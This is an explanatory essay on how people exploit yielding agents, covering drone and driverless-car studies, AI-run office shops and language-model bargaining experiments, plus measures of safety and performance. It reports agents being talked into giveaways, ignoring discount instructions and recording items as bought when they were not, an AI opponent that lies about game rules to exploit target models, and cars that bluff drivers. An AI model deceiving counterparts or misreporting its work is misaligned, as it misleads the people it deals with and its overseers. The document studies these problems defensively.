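Eleven people, ten of them men, walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone flew across their path. The leader-follower drone always backed away when a person came within a fixed distance. The one-step drone switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance. Each person had 25 encounters with each drone, and the researchers recorded how long the drone spent reversing.

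The one-step drone reversed for less time (p < 0.001). The published statistic implies a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. However, the test treats repeated crossings by the same 11 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The study does not establish that people learned to exploit the leader-follower drone. That drone reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.09). The one-step drone may also have done better because it was sometimes bolder, rather than because people could not predict it. Testing a third drone that always used the shorter distance would have distinguished between these two explanations.

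### The driving study

Sagheb and colleagues then tested the fuller MOMDP planner in a simulator with 20 college-age drivers, 16 of them men. They compared it with the leader-follower car and with a version of that car that had random noise added to its steering and acceleration. Each person met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 encounters per person. The cars again received higher rewards when the person drove more slowly.

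The percentages below are calculated from the published statistics. They show roughly how much of the variation in each outcome is explained by the choice of controller, after allowing for differences between drivers and between trials.

| Outcome with the planner | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Person's progress along the lane | Less than with either other car (14%) | Less than with either other car (4%) |
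| Car's reward | Higher than the leader-follower car's (3%) | Higher than the leader-follower car's (3%) |
| Collisions | About as many as with the noisy car (1%) | Fewer than with either other car (11%) |

All three cars slowed people down at first, but only the planner still did at the end. Its effect on speed was moderate on the highway and small at the intersection, where the safety benefit was larger. The researchers suggest that people on the highway could get past the car by weaving between lanes, which may have caused more crashes with every controller.

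Participants found the planner harder to predict than either of the other cars and felt they had to change their own driving more. The planner's reward included nothing for being unpredictable, so its unpredictability came from planning around people who adapt. Noise was a poor substitute because people could still see what the car was trying to do, even though its movements were less regular.

The 20 participants came from one university. Most were young men, and 16 had played racing games. They lost points if they crashed. Each encounter began as soon as the last one ended, so the 30 encounters are weak evidence of what people would do after a month of commuting. Older or more cautious drivers might yield for longer, or might find an unpredictable car so unpleasant that they avoid it.

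### What unpredictability costs

Some of the same researchers have since measured how people feel about such a car. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, had 30 people drive a simulated car while an autonomous car tried to merge in front of them. Each person met three versions of the car 20 times each:

- The *trust* version was easy to read and accommodating.
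- The *influence* version kept people uncertain, with a slight bias towards seeming assertive.
- The *adaptive* version switched to influence if fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded, or if it estimated that the person expected it to yield. Otherwise it behaved like the trust version.

People exploited the trust version, making more progress at its expense as the encounters went on. The adaptive version held them back about as well as the influence version did, and they trusted it slightly more.

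| Median rating, from 1 to 7 | Trust | Adaptive | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I felt comfortable" driving alongside the car | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| The car made me tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| I trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A trust rating of 3 is still below the midpoint of the scale, so the adaptive version only reduces the problem.

The obvious alternative in a game of chicken is a car that is both assertive and predictable. Mun and colleagues tested such a car only with simulated people, whom they had programmed to turn aggressive whenever they stayed sure of the car's behaviour and cautious when they were unsure. The simulated people made about as much progress against this car (1,963 units) as against the trust version (1,958), and more than against the influence version (1,534). Mun and colleagues concluded that predictability matters more than whether people expect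 the car to yield or push, but the result largely follows from the programming. An experiment with real drivers and an assertive, predictable car would be more informative than another comparison of unpredictable cars.

The newer research does not cover longer time spans. Mun and colleagues made planning fast enough to run on a real vehicle, which kept merging successfully over ten encounters with a human driver. However, they used 20 encounters per controller, fewer than in the 2025 study. The robots in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) plan over a short, moving window. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), no large datasets yet track how drivers and automated vehicles adapt to each other over time.

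Each additional person also makes the framework harder to solve, because everyone has their own z and φ. A fleet that meets thousands of drivers would need something simpler, such as the population-level adaptation rules.

### Whether unpredictability is dangerous

Safety engineers generally want driverless cars to be predictable. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose measuring how well other road users can predict what a driverless vehicle will do, and using the result as evidence in its safety assessment. They argue that people may hesitate or react unpredictably when a vehicle brakes inconsistently or fails to yield where they expect it to, which adds risk even if the vehicle obeys every traffic rule. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot yield or ask for clarification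 when its motion cannot make its intentions clear.

The driving study is inconclusive. The planner had fewer collisions than the noisy car at the intersection, but not on the highway. Drivers in a simulator also risk only points, so they may take chances that real drivers would not.

A designer can avoid part of the danger by randomising which move the car makes but not how it makes it. The car could decide well in advance whether to take its turn, signal the decision early and drive smoothly. Before they arrived, people could not count on the car to yield, but once there they would not have to guess what it would do. As with any hard safety limit, though, a person who is sure the car will brake can ignore the signal.

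Limits on the car's behaviour help too. Mun and colleagues exclude any plan whose estimated penalty, including the penalty for a collision, is too high. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) let a robot influence a person only while it still has a backup action that keeps them safe. They tested this on a simulated task in which a person and a robot handle objects together. Like other safety filters, these limits cover only the present encounter, so they don't account for a driver who has become tense or angry after twenty encounters.

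### Whether steering people can be justified

Sagheb and colleagues argue that robots inevitably influence the people around them. A designer who ignores this, for instance by making a car always yield, still affects people's habits without planning to.

This is a good reason to predict a car's long-term effects, but it does not justify every use of the prediction. Misleading people is a choice, even though some side effects may be unavoidable. The framework also counts a change in someone's behaviour as influence only if it raises the robot's reward, so the person's interests matter only if the designer includes them in that reward. In the driving study, the person's progress reduced the car's reward. That may be defensible for slowing down speeding drivers, but a firm could use the same method to take the right of way from everyone. In the example with the patient driver, the two better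 agents both produce a combined reward of 6 points per encounter, and planning further ahead only moves a third of a point from the person to the agent.

Consent is also a problem. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) argues that a robot that conceals its real dangers denies people the information they need to consent to dealing with it. The one-step robot may instead seem more dangerous than it is, but people still decide based on a false impression. Other drivers also never agreed to meet the car.

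Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, write that relying on unpredictability can be criticised as "strategic dishonesty". They propose that a self-driving car publicly commit to a rule for signalling. In their example, the car and a driver reach an intersection together, and the driver knows that the car intends to go first only 20% of the time. The car always nudges forward when it intends to go, and also nudges forward in 22% of the encounters when it intends to wait. A driver who knows this rule still does best to be cautious after every nudge, and so is cautious in about 38% of encounters, compared with 20% if the car nudged only when it intended to go.

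The public knows the rule, but many of the individual nudges are still bluffs. The rule also leaves little room for error, because it includes as many bluffs as drivers will tolerate. In the simulation, there were no collisions when the car's estimate of drivers' trust in its signals was exact. When the estimate was too high, drivers ignored the nudge, and 20% of crossings ended in a collision. Peng and colleagues have not tested the method with people.

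A reasonable test of such a method is whether it would still work if the firm published it. Zhang and colleagues' fixed yielding rate passes, because people who know that a car takes its turn in about a quarter of encounters still cannot tell which ones. A drone that always avoids hitting people would fail if they give way to it because they are not sure it will.

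## Language-model agents that bargain with people

Firms now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to sell goods, negotiate contracts and answer complaints. When such an agent gives in, it grants a discount, a refund or better terms, so exploitation costs the firm money but endangers nobody. People can exploit it without being dishonest, since asking for a lower price is a normal part of buying and selling.

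### A shopkeeper that gave in

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets and a tablet for checkout. Staff from Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, restocked it. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

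Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how employees talked the agent into issuing discount codes. Other customers then cited those discounts to get lower prices than the agent had already quoted them. The agent also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

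The shop lost money, but exploitation was only one reason. The shop's funds fell most steeply after the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss, because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. It also ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink, which sell online for $15. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

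The payoffs also encouraged people to ask. A customer who is refused a discount can still pay the listed price, so they lose almost nothing by asking. The indifference point is therefore close to zero, and even a small chance of a discount makes asking worthwhile. Refusing at random, which might stop drivers from pushing, won't stop self-seeking customers from asking. The shop has to refuse every time or make asking less convenient, for example by making customers wait or provide proof.

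Other shops and models had the same trouble. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and six language models. Andon Labs reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. The agents gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to.

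In the most extreme case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. It cancelled the orders from that promotion after someone asked whether the business could afford them. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal was effective against exploitative requests, but someone has to notice the problem before they can give the reminder.

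### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. Its report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), shows that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The agent now had a database of customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before placing an order.

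Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts.

Anthropic made many changes at once, so the accounts cannot show how much each contributed. The employees who were the agent's customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have improved the accounts even if the agent were no harder to exploit.

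Anthropic also added a second agent as "CEO". It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the CEO granted about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole payment, while a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic concludes that the business may have made money despite the CEO, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

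Some employees still found weaknesses and, for example, tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions of the shop. The reporters got the machine to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). They were trying to break the system, so their success is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would try this.

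### Successors in 2026

Lukas Petersson, chief executive of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that Anthropic's office vending machine had done so well after six months that it "started to become a bit boring" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His firm sells this kind of automation and gave no accounts to support the claim. Another of the firm's agents bought supplies for about 25 journalists, who tried to trick it. It refused their improper requests but lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not.

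The firm's San Francisco store, where a Claude-based agent called Luna makes the decisions, had spent $40,000 of its $100,000 by September 2026 because of weak sales and the cost of running the model, not haggling. An agent can therefore lose money without being exploited, so a designer has to look at individual transactions to tell whether it is being exploited.

Anthropic next tested agents on both sides of a sale. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained without further help. In the market whose deals people actually carried out, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total. In two parallel markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each person a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5.

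The strong model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference, rating the fairness of deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who used each model once, 11 preferred the results from the weaker one. A firm therefore cannot rely on complaints to learn that it is losing money to customers with better agents.

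Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave those instructions. The sample was small, but the result is a reason to doubt that telling an agent to be tough protects it much. Anthropic has since replaced all the Claude models used in these trials.

Agents from different companies may also misread each other. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents announce their moves before playing ten rounds of various games. Some models treated the announcements as commitments, while others treated them as mere talk. As a result, some agents in mixed groups earned more than others from the first round to the last.

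### Opponents that search for weaknesses

Office staff find an agent's weaknesses by trial and error, and a program can do the same systematically. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) built an AI opponent that looks for whatever earns it the most against a fixed agent, without being told which tactics to use. A program writes variants of the opponent's instructions, plays each one several times, keeps those with the highest average profit and varies them again.

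They tested six models as targets in four games, each with up to ten turns of messages and offers. In the ultimatum game, the two sides divide 100 points and each has a cost of 30, which leaves 40 points of profit to share. If they don't agree, both get zero. The next table shows average profits over 20 games.

| Target model | Opponent, before the search | Opponent, after the search | Target, after the search | Target, with added rules |
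|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the targets looked competent because the opponent got only about half the profit. After it, every target did worse on average than if it had refused every deal. The GPT-5.2 figures add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that about 7 of its 20 games ended without a deal and that it lost about 20 points in each of the other 13.

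The same pattern appeared in the other games:

- In an auction for an item worth 30 to each bidder, some opponents won while paying 5 or less.
- In a sale where the item cost the seller 40 and was worth 80 to the buyer, the targets often accepted prices that lost them money.
- In a public goods game, two players could fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each. One opponent said that only the first payment would register reliably, and proposed that the target pay at least 90. A target that agreed would lose at least 20.

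Many of these tactics were lies about the rules. One opponent told its target that a player's score was the total minus that player's share, which would make a smaller share better. Other opponents used urgency or invented constraints, which are closer to ordinary haggling. The results combine all these tactics, so a customer who bargains hard but honestly would probably gain less.

To protect the targets, Wang, Politi and colleagues selected the games with the worst losses, had each target model summarise its own mistakes as a short list of rules, and put those rules at the start of the model's instructions. In the ultimatum game, this raised the targets' average profit by between 8 and 32 points. Every average became positive but remained far below the 20 points of an even split. In the auction, opponents no longer won for 5 or less.

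These gains were measured against the same opponents that had produced the losses. In preliminary tests, the rules also worked against opponents that had searched again, though in a minority of cases the targets needed further rounds of training. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, and newer open models have overtaken the other five.

All the opponents were AI agents, so the experiment does not show how much people would gain. A person usually has only a few attempts, does not carefully track average results and may be unwilling to lie. But customers can share tricks that work, so a large group could carry out a similar search without anyone planning it. They can also have an AI write their messages. How quickly any of this would happen is unknown.

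### How people treat language-model partners

Language models often start out more accommodating than people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with human players whose partners kept changing. The people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, some models offered the other side more than half the money in the ultimatum game. However, Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* found that models that reason step by step before answering cooperate less than others. A designer therefore has to test the particular model and retest it after an upgrade.

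The 2026 experiment by Anwar and Georgalos shows how people respond to an agent that starts by cooperating and then reciprocates. Its 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average.

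GPT-5.2 yielded in the first round of nearly every game and then played much like tit for tat. When the two sides could not communicate, people yielded in 49% of rounds, and about 40% of them seemed to follow a strategy of always pushing. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always pushed first.

But these people were not exploiting the agent successfully. Against tit for tat, someone who always pushes earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points in a five-round game, while someone who always yields earns 150. Unlike people in the office shop, who learned that the agent gave in, participants in this experiment seem to have learned that pushing earned them fewer points. Both sides yielded in 34% of rounds in the first three games and in 52% in the last three.

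People yielded in 84% of rounds when they could chat before each game, and chatting before every round barely raised that rate. Anwar and Georgalos ran the sessions without chat at a different university, which might explain a small part of the difference from the sessions with chat, but hardly all of it. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though the difference was no longer statistically clear by the last three games. There was no sign of the *machine penalty*, the lower cooperation with machines that earlier experiments had found.

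In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) did find the machine penalty, but only with some kinds of agent. Their 1,152 participants played a prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner each round, and knew whether they faced people or machines. The agents ran on a language model, since superseded, that was instructed to behave in one of three ways.

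| Agent's instructions | People's cooperation, compared with human partners |
|---|---|
| Help the other player | Lower, by about half a standard deviation |
| Maximise its own reward | Lower, by about one standard deviation |
| Balance its own and the common interest, slightly favouring its own | No significant difference |

Although the helpful agents always cooperated and kept their promises, people cooperated with them less. People who had met these agents were split on what other participants would do. Some expected them to cooperate in return, and others expected them to take advantage. People who had met the fair-minded agents expected the most cooperation.

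People cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises, as the fair-minded agents did. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a firm's agent should occasionally lie to customers. It is more likely that people respected an agent that looked after its own interests as well as theirs. That explanation needs a direct test, for example with an agent that makes fewer promises but keeps them all.

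The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the 2024 experiment, partners changed every round, so people could take advantage of a helpful agent without consequences. In the other, GPT-5.2 played the same person repeatedly and responded to selfish moves. Both results suggest that constant kindness is a poor way for an agent to win cooperation, even if it can talk well.

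Neither experiment involved haggling over a price, and participants could gain or lose at most a few pounds or dollars per round. The experiments are better evidence about whether people reciprocate than about how large a discount people will extract.

### What each defence protects

A firm can combine several defences, which cover different kinds of loss.

| Defence | What it protects | What it costs |
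|---|---|---|
| Fixed price floor | A minimum profit on each sale | Sales that would be worth making below the floor |
| Approval for exceptions | Against large or unusual concessions | Staff time, and delays for customers with a good reason |
| Memory of each customer | Against repeated requests by the same person | Privacy, and unfair treatment if a record is wrong |
| Separate reviewing model | Against mistakes the first model misses | Computing costs, and false alarms |
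| Training against adaptive partners | Against tactics that have worked before | Repeated testing, and perhaps suspicion of honest customers |

A price floor is the commercial version of a guaranteed payoff. The payment software has to enforce it, because Andon Labs' agents ignored written instructions about discounts. The floor also has to cover refunds, credits and gifts, or customers will ask for those instead. In the ultimatum game, software that rejected any share below 30 would have prevented every loss. An opponent could still have taken nearly all of the 40 points of profit, so a floor does not secure a fair share. Customers who discover the floor can also refuse to pay more than that.

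Requiring approval is useful only if the person or program giving it will refuse some requests. The CEO in the office shop approved about 89% of requests for leniency. Even a generous approver slows requests down, though, which discourages people who were asking only because it was easy.

An agent that remembers each customer can use a conditional strategy, such as granting a first request and refusing the fifth. Its customer records and rules should be in a database, because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the store manager, dismissed an employee for lateness but had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. A customer can still get around the records by opening a new account or sending a friend.

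A reviewing model needs different weaknesses from the agent it checks, and enough information to judge. To save money, Andon Labs gave its reviewing models only short stretches of conversation, and they often couldn't tell whether what an agent said was true. A reviewer could check the accounts and never see the customer's messages, which would make it harder for the customer to persuade. None of these trials tested this.

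Rules learned from past losses are easy to add because they don't require changing the model. The main results in *Profit is the Red Team* cover only games against exploiters, so a firm that uses the method should also test the protected agent against honest partners and count how many fair offers it now refuses.

### A stricter discount rule

Suppose a shop buys an item for $12 and sells it for $20, and its agent takes $5 off for anyone who asks. Each month 300 customers ask. Of them, 200 are hagglers who would pay full price if they had to. The other 100 are honest customers who cannot pay more than $15. Each honest customer also buys other things that earn the shop $5 of profit a month, and will shop elsewhere if the agent refuses the discount.

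The shop could refuse all discounts. It could also ask for proof, such as a competitor's lower price, at a cost of $1 per request. Suppose 80% of the honest customers and 10% of the hagglers can provide it.

| Rule | Profit from hagglers | Profit from honest customers | Cost of checking | Total | Honest customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for anyone who asks | $600 | $800 | $0 | $1,400 | 0 |
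| No discounts | $1,600 | $0 | $0 | $1,600 | 100 |
| Discount with proof | $1,500 | $640 | $300 | $1,840 | 20 |

Refusing every discount saves the shop the $1,500 a month it used to give away, but its profit rises by only $200 because it loses all 100 honest customers. The strict rule would reduce profit if each of those customers' other purchases were worth more than $7 a month, or if more than 25 of the 200 hagglers walked away instead of paying the full price.

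The shop earns the most here by asking for proof, although it still turns away 20 people who deserved the discount. If hagglers learn what counts as proof and more than 34% of them can supply it, the shop would earn more by refusing all discounts. The shop should track how many requests pass the check each month and how many of the people it refuses come back.

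## Measuring safety against performance

A shop can add up the effects of a stricter discount rule in dollars, but the designer of a driverless car has to compare seconds of delay with rare crashes, while people keep changing how they treat the car. No single number covers all of this, so the designer should measure delays, crashes and changes in people's behavior separately.

### Five measures

Suppose testers record T encounters. In encounter t, the agent earns a(t) and its partner earns b(t), and h(t) is 1 if the encounter ends in harm and 0 otherwise.

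| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agent's reward | Σ a(t) / T |
| Total reward | Σ [a(t) + b(t)] / T |
| Physical risk | Σ h(t) / T |
| Shortfall from the guaranteed payoff | Guaranteed payoff − agent's reward against the worst partner |
| Partner's gain from selfishness | Partner's average from the best selfish behaviour − partner's average from always yielding |

For an agent that bargains over prices, physical risk drops out and the other four measures are in money.

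In Type A, Zhang and colleagues' stop-sign case, an agent that always yields has no shortfall, because it never earns less than its guaranteed payoff of 17.9 points. An agent that yields at the indifference point L, or 73.6% of the time, loses 5.1 points per encounter against someone who always pushes, so its shortfall is 23.0 points.

The partner's gain from selfishness shows that people exploit the agent that always yields, while the shortfall does not. Against that agent, a person earns 96.8 points by pushing and 65.5 by yielding, so by switching to pushing they gain 31.3 points per encounter and the agent loses 47.6. Against an agent that yields at rate L, a person earns 52.9 with either move, so they gain nothing by switching.

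If the agent uses a conditional strategy, testers have to compare whole series of encounters. In five rounds of the earlier prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, someone who always yields earns 15 points, someone who always pushes earns 9, and someone who yields four times and then pushes in the last round earns 17. Comparing only the first two would wrongly suggest that selfishness doesn't pay. Testers should therefore search for the selfish pattern that earns the most, much as the AI opponents in the bargaining experiments did.

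Comparing people who pushed with people who yielded gives a misleading estimate of the gain from pushing. Drivers probably push when they can see that the car has room to stop, so pushing looks more advantageous than it would be at a random moment. In a game or a simulator, testers can avoid this bias by randomly assigning participants to push or yield.

### Early and settled results

The next table applies the measures to two agents in Type A. Its figures are calculated from the payoffs and risks that Zhang and colleagues published, with the assumption that 90% of people yield at first.

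| | Always yields, early | Always yields, settled | Yields 65% of the time, early | Yields 65% of the time, settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who yield | 90% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Agent's reward | 60.8 | 17.9 | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Person's reward | 68.6 | 96.8 | 47.8 | 48.9 |
| Total reward | 129.4 | 114.7 | 115.4 | 125.3 |
| Physical risk | 0.00081 | 0.00109 | 0.00092 | 0.00089 |
| Person's gain from pushing | 31.3 | 31.3 | −10.2 | −10.2 |

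Early on, the agent that always yields has the higher total reward and the lower risk. Once people's behaviour has settled, it does worse on both. An average over the whole trial could therefore favour either agent, depending on when the testers stopped. Testers should plot each measure against the number of encounters and report the two phases separately.

The last row is the same in both phases because it depends only on the payoffs and the agent's policy. A designer can use it as a warning that people will start to push, even when few have done so yet.

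The length of the early phase is uncertain. *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs* (Mbelekani and Yang, 2023) reviews studies of people learning to use automated driving features. In several, behaviour or understanding levelled off between the second and fifth use. In another, drivers needed about two weeks to get comfortable with adaptive cruise control. These people were using the automation, whereas an exploiter encounters it from outside, as a pedestrian does, and Mbelekani and Yang expect the timing to differ for pedestrians. In the robot studies by Sagheb and colleagues, people were still changing after a dozen or more encounters.

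Testers can divide the trial into equal blocks and call the results settled only when the share of people who push has stopped changing over several blocks. They should decide in advance how long the blocks will be and how much change to allow. If behaviour never settles, they should report that instead of treating the last block as the final result.

### Drawing the Pareto frontier

To draw a frontier, testers need results for a range of policies, such as agents that yield at different rates.

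1. Run each policy until people settle, then estimate its physical risk and total reward, with margins of error.
2. Set a strict risk limit and find the policy within it that has the highest total reward.
3. Loosen the limit a little and repeat, until loosening it further no longer raises the reward.
4. Plot the chosen policies with risk on one axis and reward on the other. Plot their early results on a separate chart.

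Zhang and colleagues' Type B, the narrow road with falling rocks, gives the clearest example because safety and total reward conflict there. Everyone yields to the agent in each of these settled results.

| Risk limit | How often the agent yields | Total reward | Agent's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00134 | Never | 68.7 | 68.7 | −0.05 |
| 0.00137 | 23% | 77.5 | 65.2 | 12.3 |
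| 0.00140 | 46% | 86.4 | 61.7 | 24.7 |
| 0.00143 | 69% | 95.2 | 58.2 | 37.0 |
| 0.00147 or higher | 95% | 105.0 | 54.4 | 50.6 |

The last two columns matter because the frontier shows only risk and total reward. A firm that cared only about its own reward would choose the first row, which is also the safest, and leave other drivers with nothing. An agent that always yields is at the same point on the chart as that row, but with the two rewards swapped.

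Some designers prefer to combine safety and performance into one score, such as total reward minus k times the risk, where k is the number of points that a crash counts for. In Type B, the frontier is a straight line on which each extra crash adds about 295,000 points of reward. Raising k by about 3%, from 290,000 to 300,000, therefore moves the best score from the last row, where the agent never yields, to the first, where it almost always yields. No value of k gives a row in between the best score on its own. A reader who sees only the winning score cannot tell how close the decision was or what the other options were.

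### Why researchers seldom count crashes

Crashes are the most direct evidence of physical risk, but they are rare. To compare two policies with risks W₁ and W₂, testers need about this many encounters with each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [W₁(1 − W₁) + W₂(1 − W₂)] / (W₁ − W₂)²

The value 1.96 is for a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

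In Type A, an agent that always yields ends up with a risk of 0.00109, and the policy chosen by Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has a risk of 0.00086. Testers would need roughly 290,000 encounters per policy to tell the two apart, and would expect 316 crashes with the agent that always yields and 249 with the algorithm's policy. An agent that yields 65% of the time has a risk of 0.00089, and telling it apart from the algorithm's policy would take about 15 million encounters per policy.

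These figures assume that every encounter is independent. If each person contributes 100 encounters and the outcomes for the same person have a correlation of even 0.01, the number of encounters required doubles. The larger driving study by Sagheb and colleagues had 1,200 encounters per controller, so at the Type A risks it would have produced about one crash with each.

A large fleet has many more encounters, but real roads are also much safer than the simulated one. If 3,000 cars each had ten contested encounters a day, with a one in a thousand risk of crashing in each, they would crash 30 times a day. If the real risks were a hundred times lower, testers would need about 29 million encounters per policy, which would take that fleet more than two and a half years.

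### Near misses and other proxies

Researchers therefore count more common events that they expect to correlate with crashes, such as near misses or hard braking. If near misses were a hundred times as common as crashes and fell in the same proportion, testers could distinguish the two Type A policies with about 2,600 encounters per policy.

Counting near misses can mislead testers, because a change of policy can alter how often a near miss becomes a crash. Suppose an agent that always yields has 10,000 near misses in 100,000 encounters, and one in a hundred of them ends in a crash. That makes 100 crashes. A more assertive agent might have only 6,000 near misses, but if one in fifty ends in a crash, it has 120 crashes. Testers who compared only near misses would choose the assertive agent, even though it crashes more often.

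Hard braking has a similar weakness as a measure. A cautious car may brake hard because someone has exploited it or because it has overreacted to a harmless movement. A car that refuses to brake for people who cut in will record less hard braking until it has a collision. And if designers train an agent to brake hard less often, it may learn to brake just below the threshold that counts as hard.

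Another common proxy is *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. If a car is 20 metres from another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. But when a driver cuts in 7.6 metres ahead of a Waymo at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, although the Waymo would have little room if that driver braked. This proxy can therefore miss the exploitative behaviour that researchers want to measure.

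Minor crashes are also an imperfect proxy for serious ones. In 41% of the crashes Waymo had to report, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. The number of reported crashes also depends on the reporting rules. US regulators raised the damage threshold for reporting in June 2025 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*), so companies could report fewer crashes after that without driving more safely.

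A proxy is most useful when testers have checked that it predicts crashes under each policy and in both phases. If they can't check this, they should use several proxies with different weaknesses and see whether the proxies agree.

### What each kind of study can establish

| Kind of study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | How a policy performs over many encounters if people follow given rules | Whether people follow those rules |
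| Laboratory game | Whether people exploit a policy when researchers control the payoffs | How often they would do so in traffic |
| Driving simulator or virtual reality | How people respond to speeds, gaps and signals | How they respond to real danger |
| Field data | What people do in normal use, and how often crashes happen | Why, unless the operator varies the policy at random |

Research on pedestrians shows that the kind of study matters, because what people say they would do can easily differ from what they do at a first meeting. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey in which 493 people were more willing to cross in front of driverless cars than in front of human-driven ones. It also covers a French virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people hesitated longer before crossing in front of a driverless car.

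In the French experiment, people also tended to cross with shorter gaps when a driverless car gave way in the near lane while a conventional vehicle was approaching in the far lane. A car that gives way can therefore encourage someone to step in front of another driver who may not stop. Testers who watch only the agent and the person it is dealing with would miss this harm.

*Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) acknowledges that people inevitably perceive less risk in virtual reality than on a real road. Studies with physical vehicles avoid that problem, but *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) points out that researchers keep the vehicles slow for safety and so test only a few kinds of behaviour. In one such study, pedestrians were less comfortable in front of an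 apparently driverless car, but in two others they crossed as they would in front of any car.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), 13 drivers described how they responded to automated vehicles in a simulator. Five said they took the initiative and seven said they became more cautious. A study that reported only the average gap might find no change.

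### Driverless cars on public roads

The best-known prediction about exploitation on public roads is that pedestrians will step out in front of driverless cars and slow them down. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) bases this prediction on a game-theoretic model of crosswalks. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, cities might become friendlier to pedestrians, but the delays might discourage people from adopting the cars.

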